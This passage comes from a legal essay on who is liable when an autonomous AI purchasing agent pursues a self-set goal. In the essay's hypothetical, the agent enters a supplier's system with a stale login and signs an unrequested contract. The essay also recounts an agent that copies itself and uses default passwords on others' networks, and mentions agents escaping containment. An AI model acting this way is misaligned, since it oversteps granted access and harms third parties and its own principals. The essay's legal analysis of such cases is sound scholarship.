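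| Factor | What supports a finding of intent | The purchasing case |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | A wide gap between the instructions and what the agent did | Strong: neither instruction mentioned a rival's prices or a supplier's system |
| Goal persistence | The agent keeps to an objective and adapts to obstacles | Strong for low costs and steady stock; unclear for the rival's prices, which became an aim only in July |
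| Inducement of reliance | A design that predictably leads people to trust the system | Present for the contract if the wholesaler presented the agent as its buyer; absent for the break-in |
| Opacity | Nobody can explain or reconstruct what the system did | Depends partly on what records the wholesaler and developer kept |
| Deployment context | A high-risk field such as finance or healthcare, or vulnerable users | Weak: this is ordinary trade between businesses |

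Under these factors, the contract is easier to call intentional than the break-in. This is odd, because using an old login to enter someone else's system looks deliberate. It happens because reliance and context have more to do with how much protection other people need than with how purposeful the conduct was. Persistence is also a problem, because a self-set goal may be too new to have a history. A court could instead look closely at what the agent did in July, such as whether it tried public price lists before it used the login.

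Gervais and Nay do not say how much weight each factor should carry, and they accept that the same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. They would also let courts draw adverse inferences against defendants who controlled a system's deployment and cannot explain its behaviour. That seems fair when a wholesaler threw away its records, but it is harsher on one that kept them, because Gervais and Nay say that even the designers of these systems cannot fully explain them.

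The test also doesn't settle which human should be held responsible. Gervais and Nay say responsibility should depend on each party's role. Developers shape an agent's behaviour through training and objectives, deployers decide on safeguards and access, integrators fit the system into a workflow, and users decide how far to rely on it. As deployer and user, the wholesaler would probably bear much of the responsibility, but a court couldn't determine the developer's share from the factors.

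### Which defendant, and what proof?

The Law Commission calls it a "liability gap" when no person or company is liable for what an AI system does. It says autonomy makes such gaps possible but not certain, and its discussion paper proposes no reforms. Much of what it describes is uncertainty about whom to sue and how to prove the case.

In one of its examples, a healthcare provider commissions an AI system to diagnose patients. A contractor adapts another company's general-purpose model, a specialist firm helps prepare the data, and a software developer builds the rest. If the system harms a patient, the provider probably owed that patient a duty of care, but it may have acted reasonably. The data firm may have influenced the system a good deal, but it had no contact with the patient, and it is unclear whether it owed the patient any duty. Courts have dealt with supply chains before. In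 *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, responsibility fell on the producer and not the retailer.

Proof may be the greater obstacle. A claimant in negligence normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. If nobody can say why the purchasing agent used the old login, the claimant will struggle to show that a clearer instruction would have prevented it. Expert evidence is expensive, and developers may withhold technical details as trade secrets. The Law Commission warns that a model's explanation of how it reached an output may not be reliable.

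The UKJT is more confident. Lavy told the *Law Gazette* that the gap in proving causation is more theoretical than real, because courts have overcome similar problems in claims about mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. In *Fairchild*, where the limits of science made the usual proof impossible, the court accepted proof that a defendant's breach had materially increased the risk of injury. This gives the supplier little help, because its loss was financial and English courts have not used that approach outside personal injury cases.

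Other parts of the statement would help the supplier more. A court may draw inferences in a claimant's favour if the defendant contributed to the uncertainty by failing to keep records. Experts can also run simulations with different inputs or guardrails to see whether the outcome changes, much as researchers did after the UK AI Security Institute's July incident.

Two law firms' summaries of the statement seem to disagree about developers, but both could be right. Pinsent Masons reports that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. A&O Shearman reports that the more autonomous a system is, the harder it may be for courts to hold its provider liable under tort law as it stands. When people direct an agent less, the developer becomes a more obvious defendant, but a claimant may still have to persuade a court to extend the existing rules.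 In the purchasing case, the wholesaler looks like the easier party to sue for now.

It is also possible that nobody was careless. Lavy acknowledged that a reasonable deployment can cause harm, and that strict liability under the UK's Consumer Protection Act does not apply to pure software. The supplier might then have to bear its own $80,000 loss. The Law Commission questions whether this problem is special to AI, since people also cause harm for which nobody is liable. That is a fair answer for an occasional accident, but it would be less convincing if businesses regularly avoided vicarious liability by giving employees' work to agents.

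### Where the law requires a guilty mind

Matthias's argument is strongest where a rule requires somebody to have known or intended something. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products win more business, and sends them without any human checking. In the UK it is a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly to induce investment. Nobody at the company knew what the system was sending, so prosecutors would have to prove recklessness. They would need to show that the company was aware of the risk of false statements and took it unreasonably, which could be difficult if the system had seemed reliable. If they failed, nobody would be convicted of this offence, even though investors had been misled into buying.

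The same problem arises in some civil claims. According to A&O Shearman, a claim for deceit requires a human who knew a statement was false, or was reckless about its truth, and intended someone to act on it. That person need not have reviewed each message, but there must have been enough human involvement in the AI's parameters, objectives or deployment. So a supplier might win a claim that the wholesaler supervised its agent carelessly but lose one that requires the wholesaler to have known what the agent was doing.

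Gervais and Nay think recklessness can cover part of this gap, because a business may knowingly take an unjustifiable risk when it deploys an agent, even if it does not foresee the particular harm. They argue that as evidence accumulates about how agents pursue their goals, businesses will find it harder to deny that they knew of the risk. If so, the gap may narrow without a change in the law.

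## How does the law treat a result built up over many sessions?

When a harmful act grows out of months of work, it is harder to show what a business knew or how careless it was. Almost everything that led to the purchasing agent's break-in was lawful when it happened, including two instructions, a grant of access and presumably many saved notes. The agent may also have changed over those months. The records that would explain its choice may be spread across several companies, or may never have existed.

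### When lawful steps add up to a wrong

Courts mostly judge acts one at a time, but a few rules treat a series of acts as a single wrong. One is the law of harassment, which English judges considered in *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd*, a case about computer-generated letters. The claimant left British Gas in May 2006. Between August 2006 and January 2007, the company sent her bills that she said were unjustified, and threatened to cut off her gas, take her to court and report her to credit agencies. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 covers a course of conduct, so the judges considered the letters together, even though a single mistaken bill would hardly be worth a lawsuit.

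British Gas argued that the claim had to fail because Ferguson had not identified a senior person who directed the letters, or an employee for whose wrongs the company would be liable. The Court of Appeal let the claim go ahead in 2009. Lord Justice Jacob observed that real people program the computer and enter material into it. According to 5RB's *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd*, a summary by a barristers' chambers, Ferguson did not have to prove that the company knew what it was doing to her, only that it ought to have known. In November 2008, the same court had revived a similar claim against a council that had brought five sets of possession proceedings against one man, all based on the same flawed argument.

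This reasoning would apply fairly easily to AI agents, because it does not require anyone to have planned the series. If the purchasing agent had pressed one of the supplier's staff for a discount in each of 200 sessions, the wholesaler might have been liable for the series even if every message was polite. However, the case is weaker authority than it looks, because the judges decided only that the claim was arguable. *UK: England and Wales: companies, harassment and attribution* (2009), a blog post on the decision, notes that they did not examine the company's responsibility in detail because counsel had not cited all the relevant cases. Dyke argues in *Dangerous minds* that companies can still use the "directing mind" defence, depending on the statute. Harassment is also unusual because Parliament defined it by repetition. A court cannot treat a series of lawful acts as unlawful unless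 a rule makes the series as a whole legally relevant.

The idea of a continuing wrong mostly affects deadlines for bringing a claim. In *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a hostile work environment consists of separate acts, some of which might not support a claim on their own. It also held that an employee can sue over all of them if at least one falls within the filing period. The acts don't have to be part of a plan either, so the rule could apply to an agent that manages staff under a standing goal for several years. The rule adds little for the supplier, because the break-in and the contract both happened in July.

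American rules on cash show where a human plan matters. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Splitting a large sum into smaller transactions, which lawyers call structuring, is a federal crime only if the customer does it to evade the report. But under FindLaw's *§ 31.1010.313 Aggregation*, which reproduces the current rule, a bank must treat several transactions as one, whatever the customer's reasons, if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day.

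FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau responsible for these reports, received a question about a customer who gives $7,000 to each of two agents of a money transmitter on the same day. Neither agent knows about the other payment, but the transmitter knows about both. On the wording of the rule, the transmitter has to count them together. Separate sessions or copies of an AI agent are in much the same position as the transmitter's two agents, because each may see only its own part of the work while the deployer can see all of it. A rule about totals would therefore suit AI agents well, provided somebody at the deployer looks at the combined work. The casino version, CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313*, includes what an employee learns from examining books, records and logs, but an employee must still have examined them.

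### Adding together what people knew

The supplier may need to combine what different people knew, but it does not really need to combine acts, because entering its system with an old login was probably a wrong by itself. Suppose one of the wholesaler's employees knew the stored logins included one for the supplier's system, another knew that nobody needed it any longer, and a third had noticed the agent looking into competitors' prices, but none of them knew enough to worry.

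An American court faced a similar division of knowledge in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals at the time. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, though it acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers who stood trial. The appeals court upheld the convictions. It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among their employees and should not escape liability just because no single employee knew everything.

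The case supports a narrower rule than its reputation suggests. McDonough received more than $10,000 each time, so every failure to report was already an offence. The pattern mattered only because Congress had made it a felony to commit repeated violations involving more than $100,000 in a year. The jury also had to find that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties, so the court did not construct intent by adding fragments together. A teller gave direct evidence of wilfulness, testifying that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and chose not to report one because McDonough was a good customer.

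Other courts have refused to go even this far. In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard a case under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010) reports that the court did not let the government prove the required state of mind by combining "scraps of innocent knowledge" held by different officials. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Rejects "Collective Knowledge" But Shines Spotlight on Processes* (2011) predicted that litigation would focus on companies' systems and procedures instead. In a case about an AI agent, a court would then ask whether the wholesaler had any process for reviewing stored logins or reading the agent's files.

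Another problem in the purchasing case is that the most complete information may be in the agent's own notes. The Bank of New England court combined what employees knew within the scope of their jobs, but an AI agent is not an employee, so a court would have to extend the doctrine to treat a note nobody had read as something the wholesaler knew. It would be simpler to ask whether the wholesaler should have read the note, or whether its failure to look amounted to flagrant indifference.

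### An agent that keeps changing

Over six months, the developer might well replace the model the purchasing agent runs on. The agent would rewrite its notes many times and might pass some of the work to copies of itself. The wholesaler could then argue that the agent that broke in was not the one it had instructed in January.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems. Thin identity means tying each action of an AI to a human principal. Thick identity means dividing AI systems into separate agents that the law can tell apart, each with stable and coherent goals. In their main example, set in 2030, a user lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using default passwords to get onto other people's connections, including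 a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the route.

Anyone trying to say how many agents took part would need an account of thick identity. Arbel and his co-authors list six obstacles:

- Agents work in swarms.
- They combine models from different companies.
- They may change piece by piece until nothing of the original remains.
- They may last for minutes or years.
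- People can copy an agent's model with or without its instructions and memories.
- Nobody can observe an agent's goals directly, and similar behaviour may come from different goals.

A court can hear a claim for damages against a person without solving any of this, but it does need thin identity, which is a link between the agent and that person. It must know that the agent was a particular user's before it can decide whether that user was careless. Banks have a comparable duty to identify their customers, so that investigators can connect a payment to a person. Arbel and his co-authors also expect people to resist identification, since anyone who might be liable for an agent has a reason to make it hard to trace. Even when the user is identified, the court may find that they owe nothing.

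Thick identity matters if the law is to penalise agents themselves. The paper gives the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna is blamed whenever either misbehaves, so Betty has no reason to behave better unless she cares about Anna. Similarly, penalising one copy of an agent would not deter another copy with different goals. The paper proposes a new kind of company, run by AI systems and owned by people, to provide both kinds of identity. Whether this is a good idea depends on whether agents should be answerable at all.

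The wholesaler's argument about a changed agent is therefore weak. If every version worked under the wholesaler's account and on its business, thin identity ties them all to the wholesaler. The changes matter more when the wholesaler and the developer argue over who should bear the loss. A June update that made the agent bolder would count against the developer, while a note that the agent saved from the wholesaler's instructions would count against the wholesaler. Thin identity establishes whose agent committed the break-in, but not where the agent's goal came from.

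### Drawing the contributions as a graph

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a method for dividing blame among the people behind an AI system. They call it the Operational Agency Graph, and it works as follows:

1. Draw a point for each participant, and mark it as a person, an organisation or an AI agent.
2. Draw an arrow wherever one participant influenced another. Label the arrow with what happened, such as a prompt, a design choice or the creation of a helper agent.
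3. Give each arrow a weight, for example heavy, moderate or light, according to how much it matters for liability.
4. Follow the weighted arrows back through the AI agents, which cannot be liable, to the people and organisations that can.

The weights depend on three features of the AI system, each a proxy for an element of legal fault. The goals it was built to pursue are evidence of intent, what it could predict is evidence of what its makers or users should have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

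In the paper's worked example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates helpers that copy protected material. The developer bears heavy responsibility if it rewarded speed over legal compliance, ignored test reports and warnings in the agent's logs, and relied on a blocklist that was easy to get around. The user bears little responsibility if the request was innocent, but heavy responsibility if they told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions. Even then, the developer may still share the blame.

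In the purchasing case, the January and March instructions would both be light, because almost any wholesaler might give them. The May grant of access would be heavier. To judge care, Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from a 1947 American case, which treats a person as careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If the chance that the agent would misuse the old login and cause the $80,000 loss was only 1%, the expected loss was still $800, and deleting a login takes a few minutes. The weight of the developer's arrow would depend on facts that the wholesaler may not have, such as whether the agent had misused logins in testing.

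The graph is a sensible way to lay out a dispute, and it would stop a defendant from just blaming the machine. But the weights are judgements, and Mukherjee and Chang accept that a judge or jury would have to set them after hearing evidence. They also say in a footnote that their framework does not address factual causation, meaning whether the harm would have happened without a given act. This is the hardest part for an accumulated goal, because someone has to show that the March instruction influenced the agent in July at all before anyone can decide how heavily to weigh it.

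Their treatment of intent is also open to question. They compare an AI's built-in goals to a company's collective knowledge and rely on the Bank of New England case, but the jury in that case had to find wilfulness separately. The graph's arrows have a direction, a label and a weight, but no date. An expert representing 500 sessions in which an agent keeps reading its own notes would have to add a point for each important session or file, and the graph would soon become as hard to follow as the logs.

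### Responsibility for accepting

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, August 2026) starts from the recipient's side. It was published after reports of agents escaping their containment. It applies Promise Theory, which Burgess originally developed to describe software that manages itself. In this theory, a promise is any signal of what something will do, so the shape of a door handle counts as a promise that it will open the door. The basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour.

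From this Burgess derives the Downstream Principle. Whoever receives an offer, request or instruction can accept or refuse it, and so is responsible for accepting it. Applied to the July break-in, the principle works like this:

1. The language model receives a prompt and suggests using the old login. It is responsible for having accepted the prompt and answered it.
2. The agent's software receives the suggestion and acts on it. It is responsible for doing so, however bad the suggestion was.
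3. The supplier's system receives the login and lets the agent in. It is responsible for allowing access.
4. The agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for what the agent does, and the end user for choosing to use the whole arrangement.

This mostly counts against the wholesaler, which was the end user and, in ordinary language, the owner. Burgess adds that terms and conditions usually pass the risk of using a tool to the user, except where the tool has serious bugs. But Burgess also describes an agent as a proxy for the intentions of its author or designer, so the developer could still be responsible. A court using the Operational Agency Graph would more readily find the developer responsible, because the graph gives so much weight to design.

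Burgess's rule fits the law least well at the third step, where it would make the supplier responsible for letting the agent in. A system that accepts an old password has not given permission, and an intruder is usually liable even if the door was unlocked. The supplier's poor security might affect how much it recovers. A court would still have to decide who should have refused, because the rule identifies only who could have.

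Burgess writes that there may be no traceable connection between a decision and any particular human over a consistent period, because an agent's design effectively changes from one request to the next. Investigators could still find the source of a behaviour if they could preserve a detailed enough record of what each part was supposed to do. Where tracing becomes impractical, Burgess would extend responsibility to the agent itself, which existing law does not allow.

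### From January to July

Both methods need evidence of what each party contributed. In the purchasing case, an investigator would look for roughly the following:

| When | Contribution | What would show it | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The wholesaler asks for low costs | The dated instruction, and the agent's saved version of it | Wholesaler |
| March | The wholesaler says never to run out of stock | The same, with any note on how the agent balanced the two goals | Wholesaler |
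| January to July | The agent saves and rewrites notes | Dated copies of its files, and a record of which sessions read them | Wholesaler or developer |
| May | The wholesaler grants e-mail access and stored logins | Access settings, the approval, and the original purpose of the old login | Wholesaler |
| Any month | The developer changes the model or software | Version history and test results | Developer |
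| July | The agent sets out to learn a rival's prices | Everything the model read in that session, and what it wrote | Wholesaler or developer |
| July | The supplier's system accepts the old login | Access records, and any request to cancel the login | Supplier |
| July | The agent signs the two-year contract | The messages exchanged, and the notes on price and stock that it had read | Wholesaler and the other party to the contract |

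The investigator would work backwards from the supplier's access records, which give the time of the break-in and the login used. These should identify a particular session, and the record of that session should contain the instructions and notes that the model read just before it chose to use the login. The investigator would then trace each note to the earlier session that produced it, and continue back to something a person wrote. Whether the wholesaler's permission to use the login had lapsed by the time of the break-in is a separate question of authority.

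This would show what the agent had read, but not which item led to the break-in. To test that, experts could run simulations of the kind the UKJT suggests, repeating the July session with one item removed. Suppose the agent uses the old login in 12 of 100 reruns with the March instruction and in 3 of 100 without it. On these invented figures, about 9 of the 12 break-ins, or 75%, would not have happened without the instruction, which is enough if the civil test is "more likely than not". If the agent used the login in 8 of the 100 reruns without the instruction, the share would be only a third. A hundred runs would be too few to measure rare behaviour precisely. Removing the January instruction might also prevent 75% of the break-ins, because the agent may have needed both instructions.

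Even this test can mislead when a goal has built up over many sessions. Deleting the March instruction from the July session leaves behind every note the agent wrote because of it. To remove the instruction's influence completely, the experts would have to restore the agent to its March state and rerun four months of sessions with simulated suppliers and prices, on a model the developer may have withdrawn.

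### Would the logs be good enough?

Ordinary business records would probably establish the instructions, the grant of access and the use of the login. The agent's own memory is less dependable evidence. Ding and colleagues found that only 88 of the 435 works they surveyed dealt with audit, which means working out which saved records justified an action, and that even this work was shallow. One exception is a tool that lets a user edit an agent's memory and see how its behaviour changes. But if the software did not record where each item in the memory came from, an auditor can see only what the memory contains now and has to guess which note led to a past action.

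Another survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), explains why good records of this kind are hard to keep. One saved item may support a claim, shape a plan, supply a detail for a tool or change another saved item. An investigator needs to know where the item came from, when the agent retrieved it, whether it was still valid and what it affected. But agents work better with compact memories. If an agent condenses 100 sessions into a paragraph saying that the wholesaler values low prices above all, nobody may be able to tell which instruction led to that sentence. Burgess points out that records from several computers may also disagree about the order of events, which would matter if the agent saved a crucial note on the same day as an update.

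No one has tested either tracing method on records like these. Mukherjee and Chang apply theirs to five real-world cases, including a self-driving car collision and algorithmic price-fixing, but none involves an agent with months of saved notes. Burgess analyzes a generic agent rather than a particular incident. The closest thing to a test is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which used neither method. The investigators had records from just one company, covering a few days, and still could not be sure of the agents' motives. The records in the purchasing case cover six months and belong to at least three businesses, two of which have reasons to blame each other.

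The supplier may be able to avoid most of this. If it sues the wholesaler for leaving the agent access to a login it didn't need, it has to prove that the wholesaler owed it a duty of care, that leaving the login there was careless, and that the agent could not have got in without it. It does not have to prove why the agent wanted the prices. The wholesaler would need evidence of the agent's reasons if it tried to recover the $80,000 from the developer, and would depend on whatever logs the two companies had kept, by choice or because regulation required it.

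## Is the user bound by what the agent decided to pursue?

In July the purchasing agent signed a two-year supply contract that nobody at the wholesaler had asked for or read. The seller expects the wholesaler to honour it. If a human buyer had signed, a court would ask whether the buyer had authority, which is the power to change the employer's legal position, for example by making a contract in its name.

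The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines two main kinds of authority, and either is enough to bind the principal, the person or firm the agent acts for. An agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants it to act that way. It has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes it has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. An employee told never to spend more than $10,000 has no actual authority to spend $15,000. But if the firm introduces the employee to sellers as its head of purchasing, a seller who doesn't know about the limit can probably hold the firm to a $15,000 order.

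These rules do not apply directly to software, because an agency relationship needs two legal persons who both agree to it, and the law treats software as a tool. Courts can still use the rules to help decide what the user agreed to and what the other side could rely on. Baker McKenzie suggests that courts would then look at the permissions, logins and instructions a company gave its AI agent, and at how it presented the agent to other businesses.

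### How far an instruction stretches

No employer can list everything an agent may do, so section 2.02 of the *Restatement* extends actual authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law textbook, reproduces the rule. A court could apply it in these steps:

1. Establish what the principal said or did, and how the agent understood it when it decided how to act.
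2. Check that this understanding was reasonable. If the agent knew what the principal meant, that meaning counts. Otherwise the court asks how a reasonable person in the agent's position would have read the instruction, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty.
3. Work out the principal's objectives in the same way, from the instructions and the circumstances in which the principal gave them.
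4. Decide whether the act was necessary or incidental to those objectives.

A driver whose job is to take a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but may not sell a house. In another of the textbook's examples, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase agreement, but not if the seller, Paul's enemy from school, has added a clause requiring Paul to arbitrate his claims about old bullying. Open Casebook compares this with a 2018 case in which a lawyer who handled tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital's admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so.

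Most subgoals pass this test. The purchasing agent could ask for quotes, compare them and place ordinary orders without specific permission. It could also look up a rival's published prices, as many human buyers do. But no reasonable buyer would understand "keep costs down" as a request to enter another company's system with an old login. So the aim of learning a rival's prices might fall within the agent's authority even though the method did not. Whether the login gave the agent permission to enter is a separate question of computer-access law.

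Accumulated goals are harder to judge, because section 2.02 starts from what the principal said or did, and some of the agent's notes don't record either. Suppose the agent noted in April that the wholesaler prefers long contracts. The note would record evidence of the wholesaler's wishes if the wholesaler had approved several one-year contracts that spring. But if the agent had inferred the preference only from its own calculations, the note would add nothing to its authority, even if the agent reread it many times.

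Kolt points out that even a precise instruction leaves an agent to decide what to do when it acts, and that an agent must sometimes ask the principal what an instruction means. Software does not understand or believe anything in the ordinary sense, so a court would have to ask what a reasonable human buyer with the same information would have understood. That would be much the same objective standard Ayres and Balkin propose.

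### Authority that nobody has reviewed

The wholesaler gave its two instructions in January and March and apparently never returned to them. According to the American Law Institute, actual authority can end on a date the parties agreed, when the principal revokes it, or when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. None of these rules sets a fixed period, so a standing goal does not lapse just because six months have passed.

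A change in circumstances could end the agent's actual authority, though. Suppose the wholesaler lost its largest customer in June and the news was in the agent's inbox. A reasonable human buyer would stop building up stock without waiting for new instructions. The agent might keep buying, because an old summary can override newer evidence, as Ding and colleagues warn. Its actual authority would still have ended, because the test is what the agent should have concluded.

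Revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. An employee has notice once they read the message, but an AI agent could read it in one session, fail to save it, and start the next session from a file that still contains the January goal. It is unclear whether a court would find that such an agent had notice.

The wholesaler would gain little by revoking only the agent's actual authority. Apparent authority lasts as long as the other side can reasonably believe the agent is authorized, and a supplier that has dealt with the agent for months has no way of knowing that the agent's instructions have changed. To stop the agent from making contracts, the wholesaler should change the agent's instructions, tell its regular suppliers that the agent is no longer authorized, and close the agent's e-mail account.

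### When an employee goes off on a frolic

Authority determines whether a contract binds the principal. For wrongs such as the break-in, courts use a broader test if the wrongdoer is an employee. Under the American Law Institute's rule, an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. That scope includes assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. It excludes what lawyers call a frolic, an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A delivery driver who hits a cyclist on the usual route is acting within the scope of employment, while one who borrows the van for a day at the beach is on a frolic.

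An employee can therefore be within the scope of employment while doing something the employer never authorised, and perhaps even while pursuing a goal the employee thought up alone. If a human buyer had used the old login to get the wholesaler a better deal, the wholesaler would struggle to call it a frolic, because the buyer was trying to help the business.

The exception may rarely apply to AI agents. *Agents Aren't Agents*, by Cheong and co-authors, argues that courts developed the scope test around human failings such as drunkenness, tiredness and private motives. It cites *Bushey v. United States* (1968) to show that drunkenness at work may fall within the scope of a sailor's employment but not a truck driver's. AI agents very rarely pursue their own interests against their provider's, so the paper finds it more natural to treat everything they do as within scope and hold the provider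 fully responsible. The agents on the Hugging Face message board might challenge that view, because some risked their own results to help others, which is hard to describe as serving any purpose of OpenAI's.

For now, the American rule, like the English one, does not extend to software, because it covers only employees, who must be agents in the legal sense. However, Solicitors Journal reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that an employer may be vicariously liable when a human employee causes harm by using AI at work. If a purchasing manager at the wholesaler carelessly left the old login among the agent's files, the supplier might have a claim against the wholesaler for the manager's carelessness. The supplier might also argue that the wholesaler itself was negligent.

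### Contracts that no person reads

Companies have made contracts by computer for decades, and American legislation has long allowed it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as any automated means that acts or responds without a person reviewing its actions at the time. Baker McKenzie explains that a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Courts still have to decide when an agent's action is attributable to that person.

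State law has a similar rule. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Section 14, which appears for example in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes Sec. 325L.14* (2025), allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI purchasing agents can probably bind their users in this way.

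UETA's drafters reasoned that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. In 1999 they assumed that a program would stay within preset limits, but they foresaw that one might someday learn from experience and write its own instructions. They left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. Under UETA and E-SIGN, the wholesaler cannot avoid the contract by arguing that no human agreed to the terms. It could still claim a mistake, or that the agent's act was not attributable to it.

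UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, deals with attribution more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which dates from 2024 and has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does. If they have not, the system's action is attributed to the person who used it for that purpose, and an unexpected result alone does not change this. The person need not have known what the system was doing. To identify that person, UNCITRAL suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, among other factors. Most of these factors point to the wholesaler, although the developer may have controlled some settings.

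Article 8 could still release the wholesaler from the contract. UNCITRAL made it optional, because it thought that existing rules, such as those on mistake, could deal with most surprises. Unless the parties had agreed otherwise, the seller could not rely on the agent's act if two conditions were met:

- The wholesaler could not reasonably have expected the act.
- The seller knew, or should have known, that the wholesaler did not expect it.

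The second condition would usually be harder to prove. An agent that sets its own goal may well surprise its user, but the seller sees only the resulting messages. An order at ten times the market price might make the seller suspicious, but an order for two years' supply at a normal price gives little reason for suspicion.

Businesses can also settle the matter in their own contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, offer draft terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted. They give three possible definitions of an "unexpected outcome":

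| What counts as unexpected | Would the two-year contract count? |
|---|---|
| An act outside the limits or purposes set in the parties' own agreement | Yes, if the agreement covered only monthly orders |
| An act the parties could not reasonably have expected, given the system and its purposes | Probably not, if long contracts are common in the trade |
| An act that departs from the limits or objectives the user set | Yes, if the wholesaler had set a maximum length; otherwise arguable |

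The last definition would suit a user worried about an agent setting its own goals, but a seller might object that it cannot see the user's instructions. The draft partly addresses this concern by requiring each party to set up its system in line with the agreement.

### Whose knowledge counts?

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered contracts that trading programs had made on Quoine's cryptocurrency platform with no human involved in the individual trades. After a failure in Quoine's systems, some trades went through at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled them and argued that the contracts rested on a mistake about price.

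A mistake by one side generally matters only if the other side knew about it, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted when the other side had used a program. The majority looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing the program, according to Solicitors Journal, and Quoine's argument failed.

The programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always led to the same output, so the programmer's thinking was a reasonable guide to what they would do. The court did not decide how to treat less predictable systems, and its approach would not work well for the purchasing agent. The engineers who built the agent probably knew nothing about the wholesaler's business, and the notes it read in July did not exist when they wrote the software. A court might look instead at what the wholesaler's staff knew when they gave the instructions, or at what they learned while the agent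 was running. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this point, including suggestions that a system's design and the circumstances of its use could show the user's state of mind, but it left the question to judges.

Companies have had less success arguing that software is responsible for its own statements. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused to give. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), Air Canada called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's statements as for its website. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. It rejected the argument that users could check the answers themselves, and it treated the summaries as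 an expression of Google's own business.

Both decisions would help the seller if the wholesaler tried to blame its agent. But they concerned false statements by software doing its assigned job badly, not software that had chosen its own goal. They do not settle when a company must perform a contract that its agent made without instructions. *Moffatt* is also only a tribunal decision, and a higher court might overturn the German ruling.

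Schneier thinks the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, since a company would have to honour contracts that a human agent signed in its name. But the company would be bound only if the human agent had actual or apparent authority. Taken literally, the comparison would let the wholesaler argue that its AI agent had exceeded its authority.

### Would it help to treat software as an agent?

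Some scholars reject the comparison for this reason. Kolt quotes Simon Chesterman, who argues that agency law stops being useful just when AI systems become most independent, because a principal is not responsible for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority.

Cheong and co-authors object on other grounds. Agency law assumes that an agent owes undivided loyalty to one principal and has reason to fear a lawsuit or a ruined reputation. An AI agent has no such fears, and its behaviour is influenced by the user and by the companies that train the model, host it and build products around it. A developer's safety rules may override the user's instructions, and a provider may have interests of its own. They imagine a literary agency, LitAI, whose software might favour publishers that have partnerships with LitAI. The purchasing agent might likewise have preferred a seller that had a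 deal with the developer.

Cheong and co-authors also consider treating the AI agent as a subagent, with the provider as the user's agent. But a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests before those of the agent that appointed it. An AI agent cannot reliably do either. They therefore think the only plausible way to fit such services into agency law is to treat the provider as the agent and hold it fully responsible for what its software does.

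Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify problems, not to decide who is liable. He combines it with the economic theory of principals and agents, which deals with what happens when people delegate work to someone who knows things they do not, or who may not act in their interests. The wholesaler faces both difficulties, since it may not know beforehand what its agent can do, or be able to tell afterwards whether the agent did the work properly. Kolt accepts that the usual remedies may not work, because financial rewards might not influence software, people may be unable to monitor it fast enough, and it is unclear how anyone would penalise it. One suggestion is to train agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more often.

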